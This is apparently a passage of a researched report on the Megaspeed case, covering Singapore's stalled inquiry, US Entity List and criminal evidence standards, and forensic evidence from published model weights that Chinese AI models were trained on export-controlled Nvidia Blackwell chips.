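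The two governments describe the June check differently. The Justice Department and Commerce wrote that BIS agents acted "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement. The Singaporean ministry describes a voluntary American check and a separate police interview on the same day. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said the discovery came "around June" because BIS wanted to visit the company. BIS may therefore have given a little notice, but none of these accounts suggests that it explained its suspicions.

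The check did help Singapore by bringing Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, into the country. She did not live there and had flown in for the American interview, according to an unnamed source in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*. The police impounded her passport that day so that she would stay available.

Most of the information the police needed next was abroad. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. They asked the United States and the "destination jurisdictions" for information. They particularly wanted help with Super Micro, the American supplier, which the ministry says gave only limited cooperation. One of CBS's sources mentioned Super Micro's declarations about its exports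 to fill Megaspeed's orders, including whether it had registered them as bound for Malaysia.

On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked American authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry says that, as of November 2026, Singapore had received only "limited information or assistance" about the company. The ministry does not say what Malaysia or any other country supplied.

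Super Micro disputes this account. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company had engaged with every Singaporean request and that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer".

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from returning to Singapore, and handed back her passport on 26 February. She left the same day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

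Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave a milder account on 24 November, hours after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed. "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming," he told reporters, as quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. CBS's first source said that Washington had given no substantive help at all, whereas Wong's and the ministry's accounts imply that Singapore received something but don't describe it.

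Washington has neither denied Singapore's complaint nor explained its conduct. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, when the newspaper asked for comment, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the charges against Super Micro's co-founder. The joint statement on Megaspeed a few days later did not mention Singapore's requests. On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, praised Singapore's record of working with American export officials but left the investigations for Commerce and Justice to discuss, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. His praise does not contradict Singapore's complaint, which was about the Justice Department and the FBI, not BIS.

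### Did the missing records decide the case?

The ministry's statement mentions the unanswered requests just before the finding of insufficient evidence, but does not claim that one caused the other. Chee Wee Kiong comes closer to that claim in The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), where he argues that Singapore can't be blamed for failing to prove facts when others would not or could not provide the evidence. That is a reasonable defence of Singapore's conduct, but it assumes there were facts to prove.

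If the police had received Super Micro's complete order files in August 2025, they might have learned what a buyer had promised about the servers' destination. To convict Alice Huang, prosecutors would still have needed to show that the promise was false and that she was responsible for it.

| What prosecutors needed to show | Where the proof probably was | What Singapore says it got |
|---|---|---|
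| What buyers told Super Micro | Super Micro's files | "Limited cooperation" |
| Whether the servers stayed in Malaysia | Malaysian customs and data centres | The ministry does not say what Malaysia supplied |
| Where any missing servers went | Shippers and data centres, perhaps in China | Not "full information" on destinations, according to Wong |
| Whether Alice Huang knew of a false declaration | Megaspeed's messages and staff | An interview that police thought partly untrue |

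American help would clearly have filled the first gap. It could have filled the third if American agencies had traced the servers and agreed to disclose how they did it. If Super Micro is right that Megaspeed was never its customer, some other buyer made the promises, and prosecutors would have had to establish one more link between the paperwork and Alice Huang.

Singapore's refusal to enforce American export controls explains less of the outcome than it seems to. The police could not have charged her simply with sending chips to China. But between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore charged four individuals and four companies with offences including fraud over server purchases, which carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors there can therefore bring charges for conduct around a diversion when they have enough evidence.

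The servers may never have left Malaysia. If so, declarations naming Malaysia as the destination were true, and no American file could have proved them false. CBS cites a *New York Times* report that Malaysian data centres kept the chips and rented their computing power to China. Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister, said there was "no indication" that any chips linked to the case had left the country. Malaysia has an obvious interest in that answer, but in 2025 it opened its own inquiry into the three men's servers, involving police and customs, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*.

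CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. But CBS's second source said Singaporean investigators suspected that "some or all" of the servers had gone on to China. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang had installed smuggled Nvidia chips in Shanghai. Some servers may have stayed while others moved, which would be especially hard to prove from paperwork.

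Alternatively, Washington may have had little evidence to share that a court could use. American prosecutors could subpoena Nvidia and Super Micro, but they announced no charge against Alice Huang in the eight months that Singapore held her passport. They would normally have needed a charge to request her extradition. Omni's *Singapore: Vi höll misstänkta spionens pass*, a Swedish digest of a *New York Times* report, reports that President Trump was warned in autumn 2025 that she might work for Chinese intelligence. CNN's sources date the intercepts about her and Jensen Huang to spring 2026, after she had left. If Omni's date is right, Washington could have told Singapore while it still held her passport that she mattered more than an ordinary fraud suspect. But proof that she was a spy would not have proved a false declaration about servers, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

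Singapore asked for Super Micro's order files. Protecting sources is a poor reason to withhold them, because they are business records that could have been handed over without revealing an informant.

Protecting a criminal case is a better reason to withhold evidence. While Singapore was asking for help, American prosecutors were presumably preparing the charges against Super Micro's co-founder, which they announced in March 2026, a few weeks after Alice Huang left Singapore. Pressing the company on Singapore's behalf might have warned him. The prosecutors may also have obtained the files through a grand jury, the panel that hears evidence before federal charges. Prior notes that Super Micro has disclosed a grand jury subpoena, though not whether it concerned Megaspeed. Federal rules keep grand jury material secret, but a judge can release it to a foreign prosecutor if the US government asks.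 Teo, who had reason to complain, acknowledged that law enforcement agencies "often have reasons" for withholding information.

This explanation weakened after March 2026, because Super Micro's co-founder knew about the case against him by then, yet Singapore says that help remained limited. Silence also could not have kept Alice Huang from knowing that she was under suspicion. Jensen Huang testified that she called him after the police detained her, and in late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel asked Kessler whether BIS had been involved, according to the Business Times. Prosecutors could still have wanted to hide which records they held, especially with the co-founder's trial due in March 2027.

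The evidence suggests that the missing American records made a charge against Alice Huang much less likely, but it does not suggest that having them would have led to one. The bigger problem was the lack of proof of where the servers went after Malaysia, and nobody has shown that Washington had that proof in a form it could share.

### What nuclear inspectors have that chip investigators lack

Nuclear inspectors have a more established way to use other governments' secrets. The IAEA accepts intelligence from member states under the confidentiality arrangements that Carnegie and Carson studied, and treats it as a lead to verify. In an early case, North Korea declared its plutonium to the agency in 1992, but the inspectors' samples did not match the declaration. American satellite pictures showed what looked like two undeclared waste sites. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded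 access to them and in February 1993 showed the pictures to the agency's governing board in a closed meeting. North Korea refused access, and in April the board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement and reported the country to the UN Security Council.

The pictures only had to justify a demand that North Korea was legally required to meet, not prove that it had hidden plutonium, so its refusal counted against it. BIS's visit to Megaspeed, by contrast, was voluntary. BIS can restrict trade with a company that refuses a visit, but no treaty requires Singapore or Malaysia to let American inspectors in.

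The IAEA also works from a common rule and a declared inventory. North Korea had promised not to divert nuclear material and had listed what it possessed. Chip controls are American rules, and no international register shows where the chips are. Wong said that Singapore tracks how data centres on its territory use advanced chips, but that most chips sold through Singapore never enter it. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, while only 1% of the chips stayed there for use.

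Nuclear inspectors can also test a tip without relying on whoever supplied it, because uranium and plutonium leave tiny particles that swabs can pick up years later. Servers leave no comparable trace once they are removed from a warehouse, so investigators have to rely on serial numbers, network records and paperwork, all of which smugglers can fake.

Originator control still applies inside the IAEA. In 2008, while pressing Iran about documents that described possible work on nuclear weapons, the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorized to give Iran copies. Iran, which called the documents fabrications, could complain that it had not properly seen the charges it was answering. Governments can also share intelligence too late. The United States did not brief the agency about a suspected reactor in Syria until April 2008, seven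 months after Israel had bombed it, and the agency's director general publicly objected to the delay.

An equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for chips might have established whether Megaspeed's servers were still in Malaysia, if Malaysia had let inspectors in. It would not have convicted Alice Huang, because the IAEA's board makes findings about states. A criminal court would still have needed evidence that her lawyers could challenge.

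### The arrangement under negotiation

Singapore and Washington are discussing a much more modest arrangement. Wong said on 24 November that the two governments were trying "to work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", with Singapore helping to share information. He had already offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that Teo and Kessler agreed on 17 November to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government was also reviewing its own regulations and monitoring, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. Neither government has announced the terms of any mechanism.

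Since November, American rules have required exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the applications name the final users, BIS could compare them with what buyers tell Singaporean customs. That would have been useful in February 2025, when Singapore's police had only one side's declarations.

But the mechanism Wong described mainly serves American enforcement, and Singapore complained that it was not receiving information in return. Wong said the two sides were still discussing who ended up with Megaspeed's chips and whether the transaction documents were genuine. Singapore has been negotiating the arrangements with Kessler, whose bureau can share its own licence files but cannot order the Justice Department or the FBI to answer a request from Singapore's police.

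## What must be shown for a blacklisting or a conviction

Singapore's police decided in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over false declarations. Nine months later, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, the company she had run. The two decisions are consistent because American officials need much less proof to put a foreign company on the Entity List than a court needs to convict someone. The officials can also keep nearly all of it secret. A prosecutor has to show the defendant most of the evidence, which makes prosecution far riskier for an agency with a source to protect.

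### The test for the Entity List

BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* lets officials blacklist an organisation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has taken part in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, is taking part in them now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS's examples include conduct that poses a risk of violating the export rules, if the committee thinks that reviewing exports to the organisation in advance would help prevent violations.

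The phrase "specific and articulable facts" is best known in American law from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the Supreme Court used it for what a police officer needs before briefly stopping someone in the street. The officer must have facts, not just a hunch, but needs less evidence than for an arrest. "Reasonable cause to believe" may require somewhat more. Either way, a credible informant and an odd shipping route could be enough to blacklist a chip broker.

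A company can be blacklisted without being at fault. BIS notes that an organisation can pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control, such as its government persistently preventing end-use checks.

According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any department on the committee may propose a listing. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, and a department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher panels and then to the President. The company has no part in the process, and BIS does not have to warn it before publishing the listing. Once the decision is final, the entry can be published, but the procedure sets no deadline, which helps explain how Commerce could hold back more than 100 approved names.

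The published entry has to identify the company and state the legal basis for listing it, which goods now need a licence, and how BIS will treat applications. Neither text requires BIS to publish the facts that persuaded the committee; officials only have to be able to articulate them to one another.

BIS can also restrict sales to a company without public notice, by informing particular exporters that they need a licence to supply it. The test is the same, and officials can give the instruction orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. Informing exporters privately protects a source better than a listing does. But the restriction binds only the exporters BIS informs, so it works badly against a buyer that can go to dozens of resellers.

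### The text of Megaspeed's listing

BIS filed the Megaspeed notice on 23 November 2026. It named three companies in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand, and cited a "significant risk" of all seven "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips and related goods to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS also did not specify the products or their intended recipients.

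A risk of *becoming* involved concerns the future, while a risk of *being* involved means that officials think diversion may be happening now but don't assert that it is. The regulation also allowed BIS to allege that the companies had been involved in the past, which the newspapers were reporting, but BIS did not do so.

The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* quotes a stronger sentence from elsewhere in the notice, in which BIS describes the companies as "determined by the US government to be acting contrary to" American interests. BIS uses this wording in Entity List notices generally, so although it sounds like a finding of wrongdoing, the reason BIS wrote for these seven companies is a better guide to what it was claiming.

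BIS has made more definite claims about other companies. In October 2024 it stated that nine Pakistani firms had acted as fronts and procurement agents for a company already on the Entity List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 26 Companies to the Entity List* (2024). In March 2025 it listed twelve organisations for developing AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

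The vaguer wording about Megaspeed could mean that the government had little proof, or that officials were protecting a source or the criminal investigation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, listed in March 2025, publishes its models openly, so officials could describe its work without exposing anyone. That is seldom possible with smuggling. If BIS had declared that Megaspeed diverted chips, the Justice Department might later have failed to prove it. Since the regulation required only a risk, a careful lawyer would probably have alleged only a risk, however strong the evidence was.

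The joint statement Commerce and Justice had issued six days earlier was equally unspecific. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that it named neither the regulations Megaspeed might have broken nor any particular goods. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with American export controls.

### The missing footnote

According to Schneider in *Jensen Returns*, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, was recording a podcast when Commerce published the listing. He read it on air and noticed that it also lacked the Footnote 4 designation.

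An Entity List entry restricts only goods subject to American export regulations. A chip made in Taiwan is subject to them only if a foreign direct product rule covers it, and one such rule applies to any company listed with Footnote 4. McGuire argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

BIS rejected this reading. "It is now unlawful to export any advanced SI chips to Megaspeed," its spokesman Thomas Wackman told Bloomberg. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. He said this included chips made abroad. Eastland and Diaz reported that, according to a Commerce official, existing rules already gave the United States authority over advanced chips everywhere.

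BIS has the stronger argument about the most powerful chips because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it kept the separate worldwide rule on them when it amended the regulations on 19 November. Under the amended regulations, sellers already needed a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The listing added a presumption that BIS would refuse the licence.

McGuire's objection still applies to weaker chips and networking parts. He thought Commerce had either made a mistake or deliberately narrowed the restrictions. BIS did not say which, though saying so would not have exposed a source.

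### Alibaba's objection

One of the seven companies was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". BIS alleged only a risk of diversion, so Alibaba's statement doesn't rebut the notice even if it is true. To answer the allegation, Apex would need to know why officials considered it a risk.

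BIS has not said why, though a Commerce official said all of the companies had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report, uses Singaporean company records to describe the link. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and agreed that June to prepay it up to nearly $474 million. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg the money was in effect a deposit for renting computing power. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* puts prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies at about $4.2 billion.

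The security for these payments may matter more than their size. The Straits Times found that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, had pledged IT and network equipment to Apex. If Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, an Alibaba company might be able to claim hardware that it would have needed a licence to buy. The pledge would then be specific evidence of a future risk, even if Apex never diverted anything, as Alibaba claims. But it would be harsh to blacklist a customer over an ordinary commercial deposit. Nobody outside the government knows whether the committee considered the pledge.

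### Asking to come off the list

A listed company can ask the committee's chair in writing for removal. The request must be in English and give reasons, according to BIS. The committee votes under the same 30-day timetable, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so Apex would have to persuade Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, if it takes part, Treasury.

The company cannot see the file it is answering. BIS may remove a company that is "no longer" engaged in the activities or "no longer" a significant risk, wording that implies the committee's original decision was right. The written reply must state the decision and that it is final, but need not give reasons. The company cannot use the ordinary appeal procedure in the export regulations.

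The courts offer little more. A company harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge strike down a decision that the agency's record doesn't support. But *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts most export control decisions from those parts of the act.

Commerce added Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang owned by one of the world's largest shirt makers, to the Entity List in July 2020 after concluding that it used the forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. The company denied this and sued a year later, arguing that the export control statute did not allow listings over human rights and that BIS had failed to base the listing on "specific and articulable facts", according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021).

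Because of the exemption, Changji Esquel had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its legal powers. To win on that ground, a company has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and broke a clear prohibition in the statute. Showing that the agency weighed the evidence badly is not enough. Judge Reggie Walton found that Changji Esquel was unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld his ruling. Neither court decided whether there had been forced labour at the mill.

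Judges can decide whether a particular mill used forced labour or a particular company diverted servers, because these are ordinary questions of fact. There is a case for keeping them out of decisions about how much risk of diversion the country should accept, which they are poorly placed to make. An appendix to a National Academies volume made a similar argument about the previous export control law, which contained much the same exemption. It concluded that courts could review more of Commerce's decisions without harming national security, so long as they avoided political questions.

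### When judges do examine the government's reasons

Two Chinese-owned companies had more success against other parts of the government, in one case over secret grounds and in the other over weak ones.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a naval training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Neither CFIUS nor the president told Ralls what evidence they had relied on.

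The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that it could review whether the procedure had been fair, but not the President's judgement about security. Ralls owned property in Oregon, so the Constitution entitled it to know the government's intentions, see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing that property. The government could still withhold all classified evidence. Ralls settled in 2015 and gave up its Oregon wind farm projects.

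A company in Apex's position would struggle to use this ruling. The D.C. Circuit has held that foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States can't claim a constitutional right to fair procedure. Owning servers in Malaysia doesn't help, and a foreign company has no property right in future American exports.

In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies it linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The company challenged the department's reasons. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest heavily in 5G and AI, and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

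In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended Xiaomi's designation. He noted that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the leaders of an infant formula company, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He concluded that the department had not produced substantial evidence for the designation. Two months later the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

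The Administrative Procedure Act applied to the Pentagon's list, so Judge Contreras could ask whether the evidence supported Xiaomi's designation. If Commerce had put Xiaomi on the Entity List for the same two reasons, the company would probably have lost without any judge weighing them. A company's chance of seeing the evidence against it therefore depends heavily on which department lists it.

Alibaba is now contesting listings by both. The Pentagon put it on the current version of its military list in June 2026, and Alibaba sued, saying that it does not work with the Chinese military. The Pentagon has to publish only the unclassified part of that list (Defense Department, 2026). Alibaba still has a better chance of making the government defend its reasons in that case than it has over Apex. Even so, in July 2025 another judge on the same court upheld the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a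 Chinese maker of laser sensors.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

To convict someone of violating the export control law, prosecutors must prove to a unanimous jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the goods needed a licence, that nobody had obtained one, and that the defendant exported them, or conspired to, knowing this was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Suppose a Malaysian broker orders 200 servers for a data centre in Johor, and an informant reports seeing them in Shenzhen. BIS could probably blacklist the broker on this evidence. To convict its chief executive, prosecutors would have to show that the servers in Shenzhen were the ones the broker ordered, that they contained restricted chips, and that she knew they were going there. The jury might accept everything except that she knew, and acquit her.

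BIS can also impose a civil penalty by showing that a violation was more likely than not, which is a lower standard than for a conviction. For most violations, it doesn't have to show that the company acted knowingly. Congress left the APA's hearing procedures in force for these penalties, so a company can contest the evidence before an administrative law judge and then go to court. A fine can therefore get more scrutiny than a blacklisting, even if the blacklisting might put the company out of business.

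Criminal defendants have the strongest rights to evidence. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over material that favours the defence and could affect the verdict or the sentence. Court rules also entitle defendants to their own recorded statements and to documents that matter to their defence. If an informant testifies, the defence can cross-examine him. An intelligence agency may let the committee that decides on blacklistings read an informant's report, yet refuse to let the informant testify.

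### What charging papers reveal

An indictment comes well before this testing. A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens hears the prosecutors' evidence in secret, usually without hearing the defence, and can indict if at least twelve find probable cause that the accused committed a crime. The indictment must state the essential facts of the alleged offence, but it doesn't have to include the evidence for them or how investigators first became suspicious.

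In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accused Wally Liaw and two associates of conspiring to break the export control law, but did not charge the company. The public learned how the alleged $2.5 billion scheme worked, including its use of dummy servers to show inspectors. Those details can help other manufacturers spot a similar scheme, but the Megaspeed notice can't.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, and had pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and won't fit in a backpack. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* describes how the March 2026 charges cast further doubt on his argument. If the allegations are right, a front company could ship whole racks by ordinary freight.

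The charges remain allegations, since the grand jury found only probable cause. The trial is due in March 2027. The defence may dispute where the servers went, or accept that some reached China but deny that the accused knew. Even with the video of someone peeling off stickers, prosecutors need a witness to identify the person and the boxes.

Prosecutors also left out the customer's name, calling it "Company-1". Justice Department policy discourages prosecutors from publicly identifying people and companies they have not charged, because those who never go to trial can't clear their names in court. BIS, by contrast, named Megaspeed and Apex without accusing either of a particular act. Exporters needed the names in both cases, but naming Apex left it with an accusation it can't answer in court, which Company-1 was spared.

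### Secrets in a criminal trial

Defendants who had handled secrets could once threaten to reveal them in court unless prosecutors dropped the case, a tactic called graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 so that judges could decide before trial which secrets would be disclosed.

When the defence is entitled to a classified document, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them delete parts of it, provide a summary instead, or admit the facts that the document would prove. They can make this request to the judge alone. A defendant who wants to use classified information at trial has to give notice, and the judge holds a hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, prosecutors can again offer a summary or an admission. The judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make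 his defense".

In a chip case, the secret evidence might be an intercepted call in which a broker says that his servers have reached Shenzhen. Prosecutors could instead offer a statement that the broker told a colleague this on 3 March. That would hide which phone the NSA was listening to, but the defence would lose his tone of voice, the rest of the conversation and perhaps a sign that he was joking. The judge, who has read the original, has to decide whether this loss matters, without hearing from a defence lawyer who knows what to look for.

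Under CIPA, prosecutors can't show a jury evidence that they withhold from the accused. In 2008 a federal appeals court found that prosecutors had violated the rights of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, a terrorism defendant, by giving jurors complete copies of two documents but giving him edited ones. The court upheld his conviction only because the other evidence was so strong.

If the judge rejects the substitutes, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss the whole indictment or particular charges, exclude testimony, or decide a disputed fact against the government.

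This happened to the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica. Independent counsel Lawrence Walsh had charged him with lying about secret supplies to Nicaraguan rebels. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed to reveal the locations of some CIA stations and details of CIA projects to defend himself. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh refused to allow the disclosure, and the judge dismissed the case in 1989. Walsh complained that some of the facts were already public.

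### Dropping a case or rebuilding it

Most such conflicts probably end before anyone files charges. Prosecutors ask the intelligence agency what it would let them use, and if the agency would allow too little, they may not bring the case, and the public never hears about it. The lack of charges against Megaspeed is therefore weak evidence about whether it broke the law.

Prosecutors can also look for other proof of the same facts. In the example of the 200 servers, investigators would learn from an informant's report which shipment to examine. They could then get the order from the American supplier, the booking from the freight company, and the customs declarations from Malaysia and Hong Kong. If the papers show the same serial numbers leaving Johor and arriving in Shenzhen, the jury needn't hear about the informant.

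Rebuilding a case takes time, and the law limits how long prosecutors have. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, told Schneider that the government has five years to bring export control cases. Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware began in June 2024, according to customs records in Hindustan Times. On that basis, prosecutors would have until June 2029 to charge any violation in the earliest shipments.

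Lawyers call this method parallel construction when investigators conceal the original lead. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts, informants and telephone records, and told agents to "recreate" the investigation to hide where it began. An agent might arrange for local police to stop a particular lorry, and the report would describe a routine traffic stop.

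Defenders of the practice point out that the defendant can test everything the jury hears. A bill of lading is just as reliable whether an informant or an accountant led investigators to it. Critics object that the defendant can't test how the investigation began. If the first lead came from an illegal search, a court might exclude the evidence that followed, but only if the defence learns of the search. The secret file may also help the accused, for example if the informant first blamed someone else, but a prosecutor who never sees the file can't disclose it.

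The objection is strongest when officials mislead the court, as with the staged traffic stop. It is much weaker if prosecutors search the intelligence file for anything helpful to the defence and show it to the judge under CIPA. Foreign intelligence surveillance law also requires the government to notify defendants when it uses evidence derived from such surveillance against them. In chip cases, much depends on who is accused. Liaw, who lives in the United States, has full constitutional protection against unlawful searches. A foreign broker whose phone the NSA tapped in Hong Kong generally has none, so he has less to gain from learning how the case began.

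The table compares these actions, along with the private letters that BIS can send to exporters.

| Action | Standard | What the public sees | Chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter to an exporter | Same as for the Entity List | Nothing | The exporter can apply for a licence; the target may never know |
| Entity List addition | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that there is involvement or a significant risk of it | Name, licence terms and usually a brief reason | Written request afterwards; removal must be unanimous; very limited court review |
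| Pentagon military list | Substantial evidence, if the company sues | Names; more of the record if there is a lawsuit | Lawsuit under the APA |
| Civil penalty | More likely than not | Charges and final order, often after a settlement | Hearing before an administrative law judge, then court |
| Indictment | Probable cause | The alleged scheme, sometimes without the names of uncharged companies | Usually none before the grand jury; full defence at trial |
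| Conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence given at trial, including any approved substitutes for secrets | Access to evidence, cross-examination and appeal |

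## Evidence found outside government

Prosecutors who can't show a jury an intercept look for ordinary records that prove the same facts. People outside government have no intercepts, so they have to start with ordinary records. They can read contracts and tenders, take chips apart, and examine the many models that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish for download.

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of this last kind. The group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concluded that four Chinese developers had started their newest models on Blackwell chips. Its evidence came entirely from files the developers had published.

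### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training begins, software fills them with starting values from a generator of random-looking numbers called Philox, as Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* explains. The generator works from a number called a seed, and anyone who runs it again with the same seed and settings gets the same values.

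A graphics chip produces the values quickly by dividing the work among many threads that run at the same time. PyTorch, the software framework that DePue examined, sets the number of threads partly based on the number of processor cores on the chip. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

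Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, has 132 of these cores. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each core can run 2,048 threads, so in a large enough block of weights the first thread's second value should be at position 270,337 on an H100, 303,105 on a B300 and 311,297 on a GB300. Someone who knows the seed can therefore work out the core count from the values' positions.

Training normally overwrites the starting values of a model's weights, but some survive. A language model has a row of weights for every symbol in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve rows for symbols that never appear in the training data. Training may leave those rows untouched. Other weights change during training but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

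DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the best matches on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some wrong combination is bound to match well by chance. The best of *N* random scores should lie near √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, which is 7.7 for six trillion and close to DePue's figure of about 8. His strongest match for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, and the weakest single test he reported was 20.

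### What DePue found

The six models came out between April and November 2026. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so DePue estimated chip numbers for only five training runs.

| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Blackwells needed, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
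| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | Same run as K3 | |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

In the most persuasive test, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips to reproduce values from two DeepSeek models that turned out to share a seed. An H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one broke the match. Because the models share a seed, the seed cannot account for the difference between them, but the core count explains it exactly. A rented GB200 also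 reproduced all 13 of the Kimi K3 rows that DePue tested.

He checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. One of the 24 was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia said it had used GB200s for one phase of the training, and the model matched a chip with 152 cores.

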